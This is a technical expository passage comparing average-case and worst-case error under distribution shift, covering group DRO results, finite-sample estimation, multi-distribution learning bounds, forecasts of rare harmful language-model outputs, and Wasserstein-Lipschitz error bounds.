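| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by between 11 and 41 points. Equal weights achieved most of that gain on the two image tasks but none of it on MultiNLI, apparently because the network put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others. Equal weights are only a guess at the least favourable mixture, so the MultiNLI result does not refute the link to such a mixture. Słowik and Bottou also cite later work by Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved the worst group as much as regularised group DRO did.

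### When the choice makes no difference

If the model class in the two-interval example included quadratic functions, one could choose x² itself. Its error is zero at every input, so its average-case and worst-case errors are zero for any weights and any set of test distributions. In general, under covariate shift and without noise, the two measures can disagree about the best model only if the model class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain f*.

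Wen and colleagues show that less than a perfect model is enough. The measures also agree if one model in the class is at least as good as every other at each input, or merely under each reweighting the adversary may use. They illustrate the range of possibilities with straight lines:

- If the target is a cubic curve, the best line for a short central interval differs greatly from the best line for the whole range, and reweighting can help a lot.
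- If the target only wiggles slightly around a line, that line is nearly right under any test distribution.
- If the target is a line with a single exceptional point, such as one patient whose tumour disappeared by itself, the exception matters only if the test distribution concentrates on it.

Wen and colleagues' practical test is to fit one model in the ordinary way and another against the adversary, then compare the worst weighted errors of the two. A difference shows that no single model is best under every permitted reweighting. With linear models, the difference was significant on two of ten real datasets, one about liver disorders and one about the fuel consumption of cars. With a more flexible type of model, neither difference was significant. They set the adversary's strength to a medium level, and note that the test would show no problem in any dataset if the adversary were weak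 enough and a problem in every dataset if it were strong enough.

In the case of the slight wiggle, least squares may not find a good model even if one exists. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* shows that least squares can amplify a small misfit by the ratio of the test density to the training density, and gives a different algorithm that avoids this. The parabola shows a mild version of this amplification. The line 2x − 1/2 is within 0.5 of the target everywhere on [0,2], but least squares with 90% of its data from [0,1] gives a line that is off by 1.2 at x = 2.

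A larger model class may not solve the problem either. It may contain f* along with many other functions that agree with f* on all the training data but differ from it elsewhere, and all of these functions have the same training error. The networks in the CelebA experiment were flexible enough to fit nearly every training photograph, yet they misclassified most of the blond men in the test set.

### A guarantee without probabilities

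The main argument for the worst-case measure is that it gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on Q. If S(f) = 0.0889 for a given list, the model's expected error is at most 0.0889 on every distribution on the list and every mixture of them.

A solution that is optimal for one assumed distribution can be fragile. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, discusses this risk for algorithms using a game in which a player sees prizes one at a time and must take each one immediately or lose it. If the player knows the distribution of every prize, the optimal strategy uses a different threshold at each stage, computed from the distributions of the remaining prizes. It's unclear how well this strategy performs if those distributions are slightly wrong. A simpler rule uses a single threshold, set so that the player has a 50% chance of taking a prize. For independent prizes, this rule earns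 on average at least half of what someone who knew every prize in advance would get. It still requires one number from the distributions, so it lies between the average-case and worst-case approaches.

Some people favour the worst case even when the weights are known, because each test distribution represents a group of people, and a person in a badly served group doesn't benefit from a good average. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, compare two linear classifiers on an artificial population. The classifier trained on average error is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while the one trained by DRO is right for 83% and 82%. They report that DRO raises the average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%, but these averages count the two groups equally. If the minority makes up less than about 37% of the population, DRO lowers average accuracy across the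 whole population. Słowik and Bottou also describe how a gap can widen over time, as when speakers with unfamiliar accents give up on a voice assistant and then supply less of the data that would improve it.

The guarantee covers only the distributions on the list. The line 2x − 2/3 has a worst-case error of 0.0889 on the listed intervals, but its error on [2,3] is 4.76. Adding that interval to the list changes the solution to 3x − 3/2, with an error of 0.45 on each of the three intervals. If no inputs then come from [2,3] and the old weights are correct, the average-case error is about seven times what it could have been. Sagawa and colleagues chose group shifts to avoid this kind of pessimism, since using a broad set of distributions around the training data can produce models fitted to implausible cases.

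### When one environment is simply harder

The worst-case measure also has a problem when some environments are harder than others for every model. Suppose the outputs on [1,2] have random noise of variance 2, and we measure error against the noisy outputs. No line has an error below 2.006 there. The worst-case solution is 3x − 13/6, the best line for [1,2] alone, and its error on [0,1] is 1.339. The line 2x − 2/3 would reduce that to 0.089 while raising the error on [1,2] only from 2.006 to 2.089, but S depends only on the larger error. When f* is known exactly, as in the setting of Guerra and colleagues, noise cannot cause this problem, but a region where the model class fits badly still can.

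Arjovsky raises the related objection that S gives the same value to two models that do equally well on the hardest environment, even if one is worse on an easy one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline r_k from each error e_k and minimise the largest difference. The baseline r_k can be the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on ν'_k alone. In the noisy example, this choice recovers 2x − 2/3.

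Choosing the baselines is a judgement about which differences in error are acceptable, and Słowik and Bottou show that it amounts to choosing weights. Any model that minimises an average also solves the worst-case problem whose baselines are that model's own errors. For example, the average-optimal line 21x/13 − 17/39 is the worst-case solution with baselines of 0.0386 and 0.2851, because any line with lower errors on both groups would also have a lower average. Słowik and Bottou prefer baselines to weights because baselines have natural reference points, and they advise training a separate model for each group before trying DRO. If a group's own model does badly, perhaps because the group's images came from poor cameras, no joint model of the same kind will do better on that group, and the remedy is better data or a better model.

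## Estimating the two measures from finite samples

The errors compared so far were exact, because x² and a straight line are easy to integrate. In practice, we have to estimate them from a limited number of inputs. Guerra and colleagues chose the average partly because it is "more natural for learning from finite samples", but they do not explain the phrase. Loukas and colleagues make the related remark that a validation set is enough to estimate an expected error.

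A likely explanation is that the mean of a sample estimates an average without bias and with a known margin of error, while the maximum of a sample can be a poor guide to the true maximum. The calculations behind this explanation apply standard results about two-stage sampling to the measure in *Learning where to learn*, but the paper does not contain them.

### The precision of an estimated average

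Take a fixed model f. Draw K test distributions independently from Q, draw M inputs from each, and average all KM squared errors. The variance of the result follows in three steps:

1. For one sampled distribution ν', the average of M squared errors has mean R(f, ν'). Its variance is v(ν')/M, where v(ν') is the variance of the squared error over inputs from ν'.
2. R(f, ν') also varies from one draw of ν' to the next. Let B be its variance under Q, and let V be the mean of v(ν'). Counting both sources of variation, the average for one sampled distribution has variance B + V/M.
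3. The K sampled distributions are independent, so averaging over them divides the variance by K.

The variance of the estimate is therefore

B/K + V/(KM),

and its mean is exactly A_Q(f) for any K and M. The formula needs B and V to be finite, but it does not depend on how many test distributions are possible or on the dimension of the inputs.

In the shifted-Gaussian example, the error on one test distribution is m² + 1, so B is the variance of m², which is 2. For a fixed m, the variance of u² is 4m² + 2, and its mean over m is V = 6. With 600 labels to spend, the choice of K and M matters a good deal:

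| Test distributions (K) | Inputs from each (M) | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.332 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.316 |

The true value is 2. With only 20 distributions, even unlimited labels cannot bring the standard error below 0.316, because the estimate still depends on which distributions were drawn. For a fixed number of labels, labeling one input per distribution is always best, and this is equivalent to sampling from the test mixture.

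That changes if finding a new distribution also takes substantial work, as when each one is a new patient. If finding a distribution takes as much work as labeling c inputs, the best number of inputs from each is √(cV/B), which is six in the Gaussian example with c = 12.

In the function-fitting experiments of Guerra and colleagues, Q consists of ten test distributions and all ten are tested, so the first term, B/K, drops out and only the choice of inputs adds noise. They drew 5,000 inputs from each distribution, used 500 of them while choosing the training distribution, and kept 4,500 for the final test. If the goal were to estimate the model's performance on further distributions from the same random generator, these ten would be only a sample, and the first term would return as B/10. Guerra and colleagues warn that a small, fixed sample from Q may represent the test mixture poorly.

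All this assumes that the model was fixed before the test inputs were drawn. If someone compares many models on the same sample and reports the lowest estimated average error, that figure will tend to be too low.

### The largest error in a sample

The same sample gives much less information about the worst case. Even if R(f, ν') could be measured exactly on every sampled distribution in the Gaussian example, the largest of the values m² + 1 would have a median of about 5.5 for 20 draws, 11.6 for 600 and 20 for 60,000. This median grows without bound as the number of draws increases, because the worst-case error over all m is infinite. From 20 to 60,000 draws, the standard error of the average falls from 0.316 to 0.006.

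If the worst-case error is finite, the largest error in the sample may approach it as the sample grows, but how fast depends on how often Q produces distributions near the worst one. In the two-interval example, 30 draws miss the interval [1,2] with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If [1,2] had probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, they would miss it 97% of the time. Someone who has the list of intervals can avoid this problem by testing both directly, but this isn't practical when the set is too large to go through.

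For any Q and any model, 30 draws give 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of test distributions, weighted by Q, have higher error than the sample maximum. If the true share were larger, all 30 draws would have missed the worst 9.5%, which happens with probability 0.905³⁰, or 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 draws, and 0.1% takes 2,995. These limits don't measure how much worse the unseen distributions might be.

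### Noise makes a maximum too high

Even with a short list of distributions, each of them tested, estimating the maximum has a problem that estimating the average does not. Suppose a model's true error is 1 on each of two distributions, and independent, normally distributed estimates of the two errors have a standard error of 0.2. The average of the estimates is right on average. The larger estimate has an expected value of

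1 + 0.2/√π = 1.11,

because taking the larger one favours whichever estimate happened to come out high. With ten such distributions the expected maximum is 1.31, and with a hundred it is 1.50. Halving the bias takes four times as many inputs from every distribution.

The bias almost disappears if one distribution is clearly the worst. With true errors of 1 and 2 and the same noise, the larger estimate nearly always comes from the distribution with the larger true error. But the bias is largest when distributions tie for the worst, and training for the worst case tends to produce such ties. The line 2x − 2/3, for example, has an error of 4/45 on both intervals.

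A simple remedy is to split the data in half, pick the distribution that looks worst on the first half, and estimate the error on that distribution from the second. In the example with two true errors of 1, the estimate from the second half is unbiased, though noisier. If the true errors differ, the distribution that looks worst on the first half will sometimes not be the worst, and the estimate will then tend to be too low instead of too high.

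### Gradients from small batches

Bias also affects training. Large models learn from minibatches, which are small random sets of examples. The training algorithm estimates the gradient of the loss from each batch and uses it to update the parameters. For an average loss, even a batch of one example gives the right gradient on average, because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that this fails when the loss contains a maximum over test distributions.

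Worst-case loss can be defined using an adversary who reweights the training examples. In one version, the adversary can multiply an example's ordinary weight by at most 1/α, so the worst-case loss is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. When this loss is estimated from a batch, the adversary can only reweight the examples in that batch.

Suppose that 10% of examples have a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0, and α = 0.1. The true worst-case loss is 1. In a batch of ten, the adversary can put all the weight on one example, but only 65% of batches contain an example with loss 1, so the worst-case loss computed from a batch averages 0.65. The average rises to 0.88 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

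This bias is downward because a small batch may leave out the examples that the worst distribution would emphasise. In the two-distribution example, every distribution was on the list, and noise in measuring them pushed the maximum up. Levy and colleagues prove that, on average, the batch loss never exceeds the true worst-case loss. For bounded losses, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), where n is the batch size. It shrinks like 1/n if the losses are spread smoothly instead of jumping between values.

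They also give an estimator that removes most of the bias. It takes the gradient from a small batch and adds a correction from a larger batch of random size. To compute the correction, they subtract the mean of the gradients on the larger batch's two halves from the gradient on the whole batch, then divide the difference by the probability of choosing that batch size. The estimator has the same expected value as the gradient on the largest permitted batch, but the expected number of examples it uses grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

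With this estimator, getting within ε of the lowest worst-case loss takes a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/(αε²), up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary training takes about 1/ε², so guarding against the worst 1% of examples can take about a hundred times as many evaluations. Levy and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do much better in general. Their theory applies only to convex losses with bounded values and slopes, which excludes most neural networks.

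In practice the bias was a smaller problem than the theory allows. Levy and colleagues trained linear models to recognise digits and classify ImageNet photographs. Batch bias caused negligible error even with batches of ten. The corrected estimator did worse than ordinary minibatches with well-chosen settings, because its gradients were noisier. Both needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than using the full data at every step.

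Sagawa and colleagues' group-based training instead carries the adversary's weights over from one step to the next. While the weights stay fixed, the loss is an ordinary weighted average, and its batch gradient is unbiased.

### What the worst of k distributions costs

Multi-distribution learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs to find a model that does well on the worst of k distributions. The learner can draw examples from any of them, and its model's worst-case error must be within ε of the lowest in the model class.

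Most of these results concern classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension d measures the richness of a class of classifiers. It is the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, d is 3. Learning from a single distribution takes about d/ε² examples. This figure and all those that follow leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Learning for the average over k distributions takes the same number of examples for any k, because the average error is the error on a single mixture of the distributions.

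If a learner fixes equal sample sizes for all k distributions in advance, learning for the worst case can take about k times as many examples as learning for a single distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues showed in 2022 that a learner can use far fewer examples by choosing which distribution to sample next as it learns. They also proved that, for classes of VC dimension d, any method needs at least about (d + k)/ε² examples in general, but their method needed an extra dk/ε.

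*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap with an algorithm that needs only (d + k)/ε² samples. The algorithm uses the same kind of game between learner and adversary as DRO. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same figure by another method at about the same time.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues assumes a bounded loss and produces a randomised model, which picks a classifier from the class at random. They prove that if the result must be a single classifier from the class, the worst case can require about dk/ε² examples after all. With d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the figures are:

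| Goal | Order of the number of examples | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the k distributions | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Worst of k, randomised model | (d + k)/ε² | 15,000 |
| Worst of k, one classifier from the class | dk/ε² | 500,000 |

The restriction to one classifier matters less for squared error. Because squared error is convex, averaging the predictions of several models is at least as good on every distribution as picking one of the models at random. However, the averaged model may lie outside the original class.

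The additive sample size also depends on being able to go back for more data. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) compares methods by the number of rounds in which they collect samples. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, about log k rounds are enough to learn from (d + k)/ε examples, while a learner that cannot adapt needs about dk/ε. Without a perfect classifier, the earlier methods that use about (d + k)/ε² examples, including that of Zhang and colleagues, need a number of rounds that grows at least as a power of 1/ε. The 2025 paper's method needs only about √k rounds. A hospital that collects all its data in one campaign cannot use a method that needs several rounds.

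Choosing carefully which inputs to label does not remove the dependence on k either. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies this setting, counting only the labels a learner requests and not the unlabeled inputs it sees. It constructs a problem with k distributions on separate parts of the input space, where labels from one part give no information about the others. Any learner that outputs a classifier from the class then needs a number of labels proportional to k, even if a perfect classifier exists.

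### The cost of checking every distribution

*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) shows that noisy labels can make the gap between the measures much wider. The paper assumes that one classifier is best on all k distributions and that each label disagrees with it with probability at most η < 1/2. For a single distribution and a fixed η, this assumption reduces the number of samples needed from d/ε² to d/ε. If the same saving carried over to k distributions, the number would be (d + k)/ε.

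Their algorithm shows why the hope fails. It may return a different classifier for each distribution, and it works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on an equal mixture of all the distributions not yet dealt with, until its average excess error is at most ε/2. The excess is measured against the best classifier.
2. At most half of those distributions can then have an excess of ε or more, since otherwise the average would be above ε/2.
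3. Test the classifier on each distribution separately, and set aside the ones on which it does well.
4. Repeat with the rest.

Step 1, average-case learning, needs relatively few examples. Step 3 needs many more because it requires a test on every distribution, and each test takes about η/ε² examples to tell an error rate of η from one of η + ε when ε is small. With no label noise, a test takes only about 1/ε examples, and the total is (d + k)/ε, as hoped.

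Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this testing cost is unavoidable unless learning each distribution separately is cheaper. With a noise rate of one quarter on every distribution, any method needs at least about

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. For d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 600,000. The average over the same 50 distributions would take 100,000, and learning each one separately would take 5 million.

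Learning can require even more examples if the goal is to match the lowest possible error on each distribution and those errors are unknown beforehand. This goal is close to using each distribution's own best error as its baseline, the usual remedy when one environment is harder than the rest. Hanashiro and colleagues show that not knowing the baselines can add about k√d/ε examples, or 158,000 in the same case.

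These bounds do not directly apply to Guerra and colleagues' setting, where an oracle returns exact outputs and the error is squared, but testing is still needed there. Estimating the error on one distribution to within ε takes about v(ν')/ε² inputs, so certifying k distributions separately takes about k times as many inputs as certifying one. Certifying the average does not require this k-fold increase.

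### Accuracy at every input

When every test distribution is possible, S is the largest error at any input. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) study how many samples it takes to keep that error small when the target function is a ReLU network of known size. A ReLU network is a neural network built from functions that are zero up to a threshold and linear beyond it.

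In one example, a network with a single input was trained on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

For example, if a model misses a triangular bump of height 1 and width 0.001 on the interval from 0 to 1, its largest error is 1 but its mean squared error is only about 0.0003. In one dimension, about a thousand well-placed samples would be enough to find the bump. With ten input variables, a bump one tenth as wide as the range of each variable could be in any of 10¹⁰ separate places, and a small network can represent it in any of them.

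Berner and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty affects every possible learning algorithm, including those that choose each sample after seeing the results of earlier ones. If the target can be any network of a given size with bounded coefficients, their lower bound on the number of samples needed for accuracy ε at every input grows in proportion to ε^(−D), where D is the number of input variables. For D = 15, halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 32,768. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of layers. For 15 inputs, seven layers, coefficients of at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. For mean squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only as a power of D.

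The result assumes that nothing is known about the target except the size of the network and the limits on its coefficients. A polynomial in one variable of degree less than m is determined by m samples, so for such polynomials, accuracy everywhere takes no more samples than accuracy on average. Berner and colleagues also note that with tight limits on the coefficients, the exponential growth appears only when the required accuracy is very high. A physical problem with a known smooth solution may therefore need far fewer samples than their bound suggests.

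### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

The largest errors in a sample often follow a pattern that can help estimate the size of rarer errors. In the Gaussian example, one test distribution in 60 has an error above 6.7, and one in 600 has an error above 10.9. Each tenfold step towards rarer distributions adds roughly the same amount, so extending this trend by two more steps predicts that one in 60,000 has an error above 19.2, compared with a true figure of 19.5.

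Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same idea to predict failures that a small test of a language model would miss. For each query, they consider the probability p that the model's random answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. A query then plays the part of a test distribution, since p is an average over possible answers. The quantity they forecast is the largest p among n queries, from a test with only m of them:

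1. Measure p for each of the m test queries, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute the logarithm of the fraction of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. For one of them, the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the fraction above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this form, but it remains an assumption.

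One test of the method covered 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. Each misuse forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

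The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average to give a mean of 1.7. The average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

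In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The method's average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and it correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the largest p would exceed one half. But measuring p by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. If p is 1 in 10,000, then 500 answers to the same query have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

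*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate p from fewer answers. The method draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then multiplies each result by the ratio of the answer's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average of these weighted results estimates p for the original model. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The paper then combines these estimates with extreme value theory to forecast the average and worst risk on unseen queries.

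Measuring each query more accurately does not make the extrapolation more reliable. Suppose that in the Gaussian example one test distribution in 10,000 had an error of 1,000 for some unrelated reason. A sample of 600 would miss all such distributions 94% of the time, and the fitted line would still predict about 19 for the one-in-60,000 level. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and that fitting only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

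The forecast also estimates the worst of n draws from a given distribution Q, not the worst-case error S. It therefore needs Q, or at least a sample from it, and loses the main advantage of worst-case analysis. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when that distribution changes. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query could change p by several powers of ten, so even a modest change in how people phrase their requests might matter. An attacker who rewrites each query after seeing the last answer is no longer drawing from the tested distribution.

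## Bounding the error by the distance between training and test inputs

The estimates so far all need the true outputs for a sample of test inputs. Without them, one can still put an upper limit on the out-of-distribution error. If the model's error is small on the training inputs and changes slowly as the input changes, it can't be very large on test inputs close to the training inputs.

### Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distances

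The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of input:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(u) − f(u')| / |u − u'| over all pairs of different inputs.

The Lipschitz constant of the line x − 1/6 is 1. For x² on the interval [0,2], it is 4, the slope at x = 2. On the whole real line, x² has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit.

The Wasserstein distance defined earlier is W1. A transport plan pairs inputs u from one distribution with inputs u' from the other, and W1 is the smallest mean of |u − u'| over all plans. W2 is the square root of the smallest mean of |u − u'|², and is never below W1. The uniform distributions on [0,1] and [1,2] differ by a shift of 1, so both distances between them are 1. For normal distributions on a line, W2² is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations,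 so N(0, 1) and N(m, 1) are |m| apart in W2.

### The proof for absolute error

Proposition 3.1 of Guerra and colleagues starts with the mean absolute error. For any two distributions ν and ν' whose inputs have finite average size,

mean of |f* − f| under ν' ≤ mean of |f* − f| under ν + C · W1(ν, ν'),

where C = Lip(f*) + Lip(f). The argument is short:

1. Write φ(u) = |f*(u) − f(u)|. Going from u to u' changes f* by at most Lip(f*) · |u − u'| and f by at most Lip(f) · |u − u'|, so φ changes by at most C · |u − u'|.
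2. Take any transport plan from ν to ν'. The mean of φ under ν' minus its mean under ν equals the mean of φ(u') − φ(u) over the pairs, which is at most C times the mean distance moved.
3. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, whose mean distance is W1.

Guerra and colleagues replace steps 2 and 3 with Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the theorem that W1 equals the largest difference in means over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the direct argument with plans.

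For the earlier line x − 1/6, fitted on [0,1] and used on [1,2], the mean absolute error on [0,1] is 0.064, C is 4 + 1 = 5 and W1 is 1, so the bound is 5.06. The true mean absolute error on [1,2] is 1. Much of the gap comes from adding the two Lipschitz constants, which allows for the target rising as steeply as it can while the model falls. The difference between target and model, x² − x + 1/6, never changes faster than 3 per unit on [0,2], and using 3 in place of 5 lowers the bound to 3.06. If f is identical to f*, the error is zero everywhere, but the bound is still 2 · Lip(f*) · W1.

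### Squared error and the second moments

R(f, ν') uses squared error, and the square of a Lipschitz function need not be Lipschitz: u² gets steeper and steeper. The proof deals with this by factoring,

φ(u')² − φ(u)² = (φ(u') + φ(u)) · (φ(u') − φ(u)).

The second factor is at most C · |u − u'|, as before. The first has no fixed limit, but it can grow no faster than the inputs do, because |f(u)| ≤ |f(0)| + Lip(f) · |u|. Averaging the product over the best W2 plan and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two factors. The second yields C · W2, and the first yields the second moments, where m₂(ν) is the mean of |u|² under ν. The result is

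R(f, ν') ≤ R(f, ν) + c · W2(ν, ν'),

c = C · √( 4C² [m₂(ν) + m₂(ν')] + 16 [|f*(0)|² + |f(0)|²] ).

The constant c in the bound can be very large. For the predictor x − 1/6, with training inputs in [0,1] and test inputs in [1,2], c is about 82, so the bound is also about 82, while the true error is 1.34.

One can do better by squaring last. Step 1 and the triangle inequality for root-mean-square values give

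√R(f, ν') ≤ √R(f, ν) + C · W2(ν, ν'),

with no second moments at all. In the same example this limits the squared error to (0.075 + 5)², or about 25.8, which is still 19 times too high.

### From one test distribution to the average

Averaging the squared-error bound over ν' drawn from Q, with Cauchy–Schwarz once more, gives Corollary 3.2:

A_Q(f) ≤ R(f, ν) + √(mean of c²) · √(mean of W2(ν, ν')²).

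R(f, ν) is the training error given unlimited data. The middle quantity is a constant that depends on the Lipschitz constants and the size of the inputs, and the last is the root mean squared distance from the training distribution to the test distributions. Everything except the training error can be bounded without test labels, given limits on the Lipschitz constants and on the outputs at zero. Guerra and colleagues base one of their algorithms for choosing ν on this inequality.

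In the shifted-Gaussian example, let the training distribution be N(0, 1). The training error is 1, C is 1 and both functions are zero at zero. For a test distribution N(m, 1), the squared distance is m² and c² is 4(1 + 1 + m²). The mean of m² is 1, so the mean of c² is 12. Corollary 3.2 therefore bounds the average error by 1 + √12, or about 4.46, while the true average is 2.

The bound improves if we replace Q with its mixture N(0, 2) before measuring distance, which the mixture identity permits. The distance between N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) is only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

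| Method | Limit on the average-case error |
|---|---|
| Corollary 3.2, with the distance to each test distribution | 1 + √12 = 4.46 |
| The same bound, with the distance to the mixture | 1 + √12 · (√2 − 1) = 2.43 |
| Squaring last, for each test distribution, then averaging | 3.60 |
| Squaring last, with the distance to the mixture | 2.00 |
| Using the largest distance to any test distribution | infinite |

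The infinite bound in the last row is correct, since the worst-case error over all N(m, 1) is infinite. The bound in the fourth row is exact because the way to turn N(0, 1) into N(0, 2) that moves the inputs least overall is to multiply every input by √2, which in this example also multiplies every error by √2.

The mixture helps because mixing never increases Wasserstein distance (Lemma C.2 of Guerra and colleagues). Given a plan for moving ν to each test distribution, carrying out all the plans together, each with its weight under Q, moves ν to the mixture. The mean squared distance moved is the average over the separate plans, so the best plan for the mixture does at least as well, and it can do much better. In the example, the separate plans shift a bell curve to the right for one test distribution and to the left for another, whereas moving ν to the mixture takes only a slight stretch.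 The constant doesn't change, because c² depends linearly on m₂(ν') and the mean of m₂(ν') is the second moment of the mixture. So using the mixture never makes the bound in Corollary 3.2 worse.

Distances to mixtures can be hard to calculate, so for randomly drawn normal distributions, Guerra and colleagues bound the mixture distance by the distance between the laws of the means and of the covariances. That distance is easier to compute, but here the random means lie a root-mean-square distance of 1 from the training mean of 0, and the limit goes back up to 4.46.

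### When the bound favours the wrong training distribution

A loose bound is an unreliable way to compare training distributions, because the distribution with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower error.

Suppose the test distributions are uniform on [0,1] and uniform on [1,2], with equal weight. We can compare training on their mixture, which is uniform on [0,2], with training on their Wasserstein barycenter, which is uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. The barycenter is the distribution with the smallest mean squared W2 distance to the two test distributions.

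| Training distribution | Root mean squared distance | Corollary 3.2 | True average-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0.5, 1.5] | 0.50 | 57 | 0.151 |
| Uniform on [0,2] | 0.58 | 69 | 0.089 |

Training on the barycenter, [0.5, 1.5], gives a smaller bound than training on the mixture, [0, 2], but an error 70% higher. The barycenter lies between the test distributions instead of covering them, so the fitted line, 2x − 11/12, does badly near 0 and 2. Measuring distance to the mixture ranks the two correctly in this case. The distance from [0, 2] is then zero and its bound equals its error, 0.089, while the bound for [0.5, 1.5] is about 33.

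The function-fitting experiments of Guerra and colleagues gave a similar result. They trained models on 1,024 samples from the barycenter of their ten test distributions and, separately, on 1,024 samples from the mixture. The mixture gave the lower error in five of six problems, such as 0.308 against 0.546 in the problem with two input variables. In the sixth, the barycenter gave the lower error, 0.021 against 0.022, but the difference is within the variation between runs. These results are evidence against using distance alone as a guide, but not quite against Corollary 3.2 as a whole, which also includes the training error and the constant.

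### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

Guerra and colleagues point out that their inequalities apply equally to trained and arbitrary models. A network whose training has made its outputs smooth and reasonable outside the training region has the same error bound as one built to fail there, provided the two have the same training error, Lipschitz constant and output at zero. A tighter bound for trained models would require probabilistic estimates of the Lipschitz constant that training produces, and they call obtaining these a challenging theoretical task.

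Even for a single trained network, the constant is hard to compute. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025), which relies on a bound of the same type, notes that computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Some architectures keep the constant below a chosen value by design, but this restricts what the network can represent.

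In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the Lipschitz constant, to bound how much performance on the original data may change when a model is replaced by an updated version trained on shifted data. They compute how steeply the loss changes at each of a set of held-out examples and take a high quantile of these slopes, such as the 99th percentile, as the constant. Their guarantee holds if this estimate is at least as large as the true constant. That will rarely be the case, because the true constant is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, including those above the quantile. The bound can still serve as a diagnostic score. In their tests on synthetic data and images, it rose and fell with the actual change in performance, which may be enough for an engineer to decide whether to hold back an update.

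The earlier bound closest to Proposition 3.1 comes from Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation*. Their neural operators, which are networks for operator learning, predict a sound wave's pressure field from the speed of sound at each point. Unlike Guerra and colleagues, they include the effect of finite training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every operator in the class satisfies

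test error ≤ L̄ · (training error on N samples + ε + a sampling term + Σ√(2 log(1/δ)) / √N).

Here ε is an upper limit on the W1 distance between the training and test distributions of input-output pairs, Σ measures the spread of the training inputs, and L̄ is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss, the target and the operator class, with either of the last two replaced by 1 if it is smaller than 1. The bound holds for every model in the class, so it applies to whichever one training selects, but it is no tighter for that model than for the others. It also multiplies the training error by L̄, a factor that the duality argument does not require and that Proposition 3.1 avoids.

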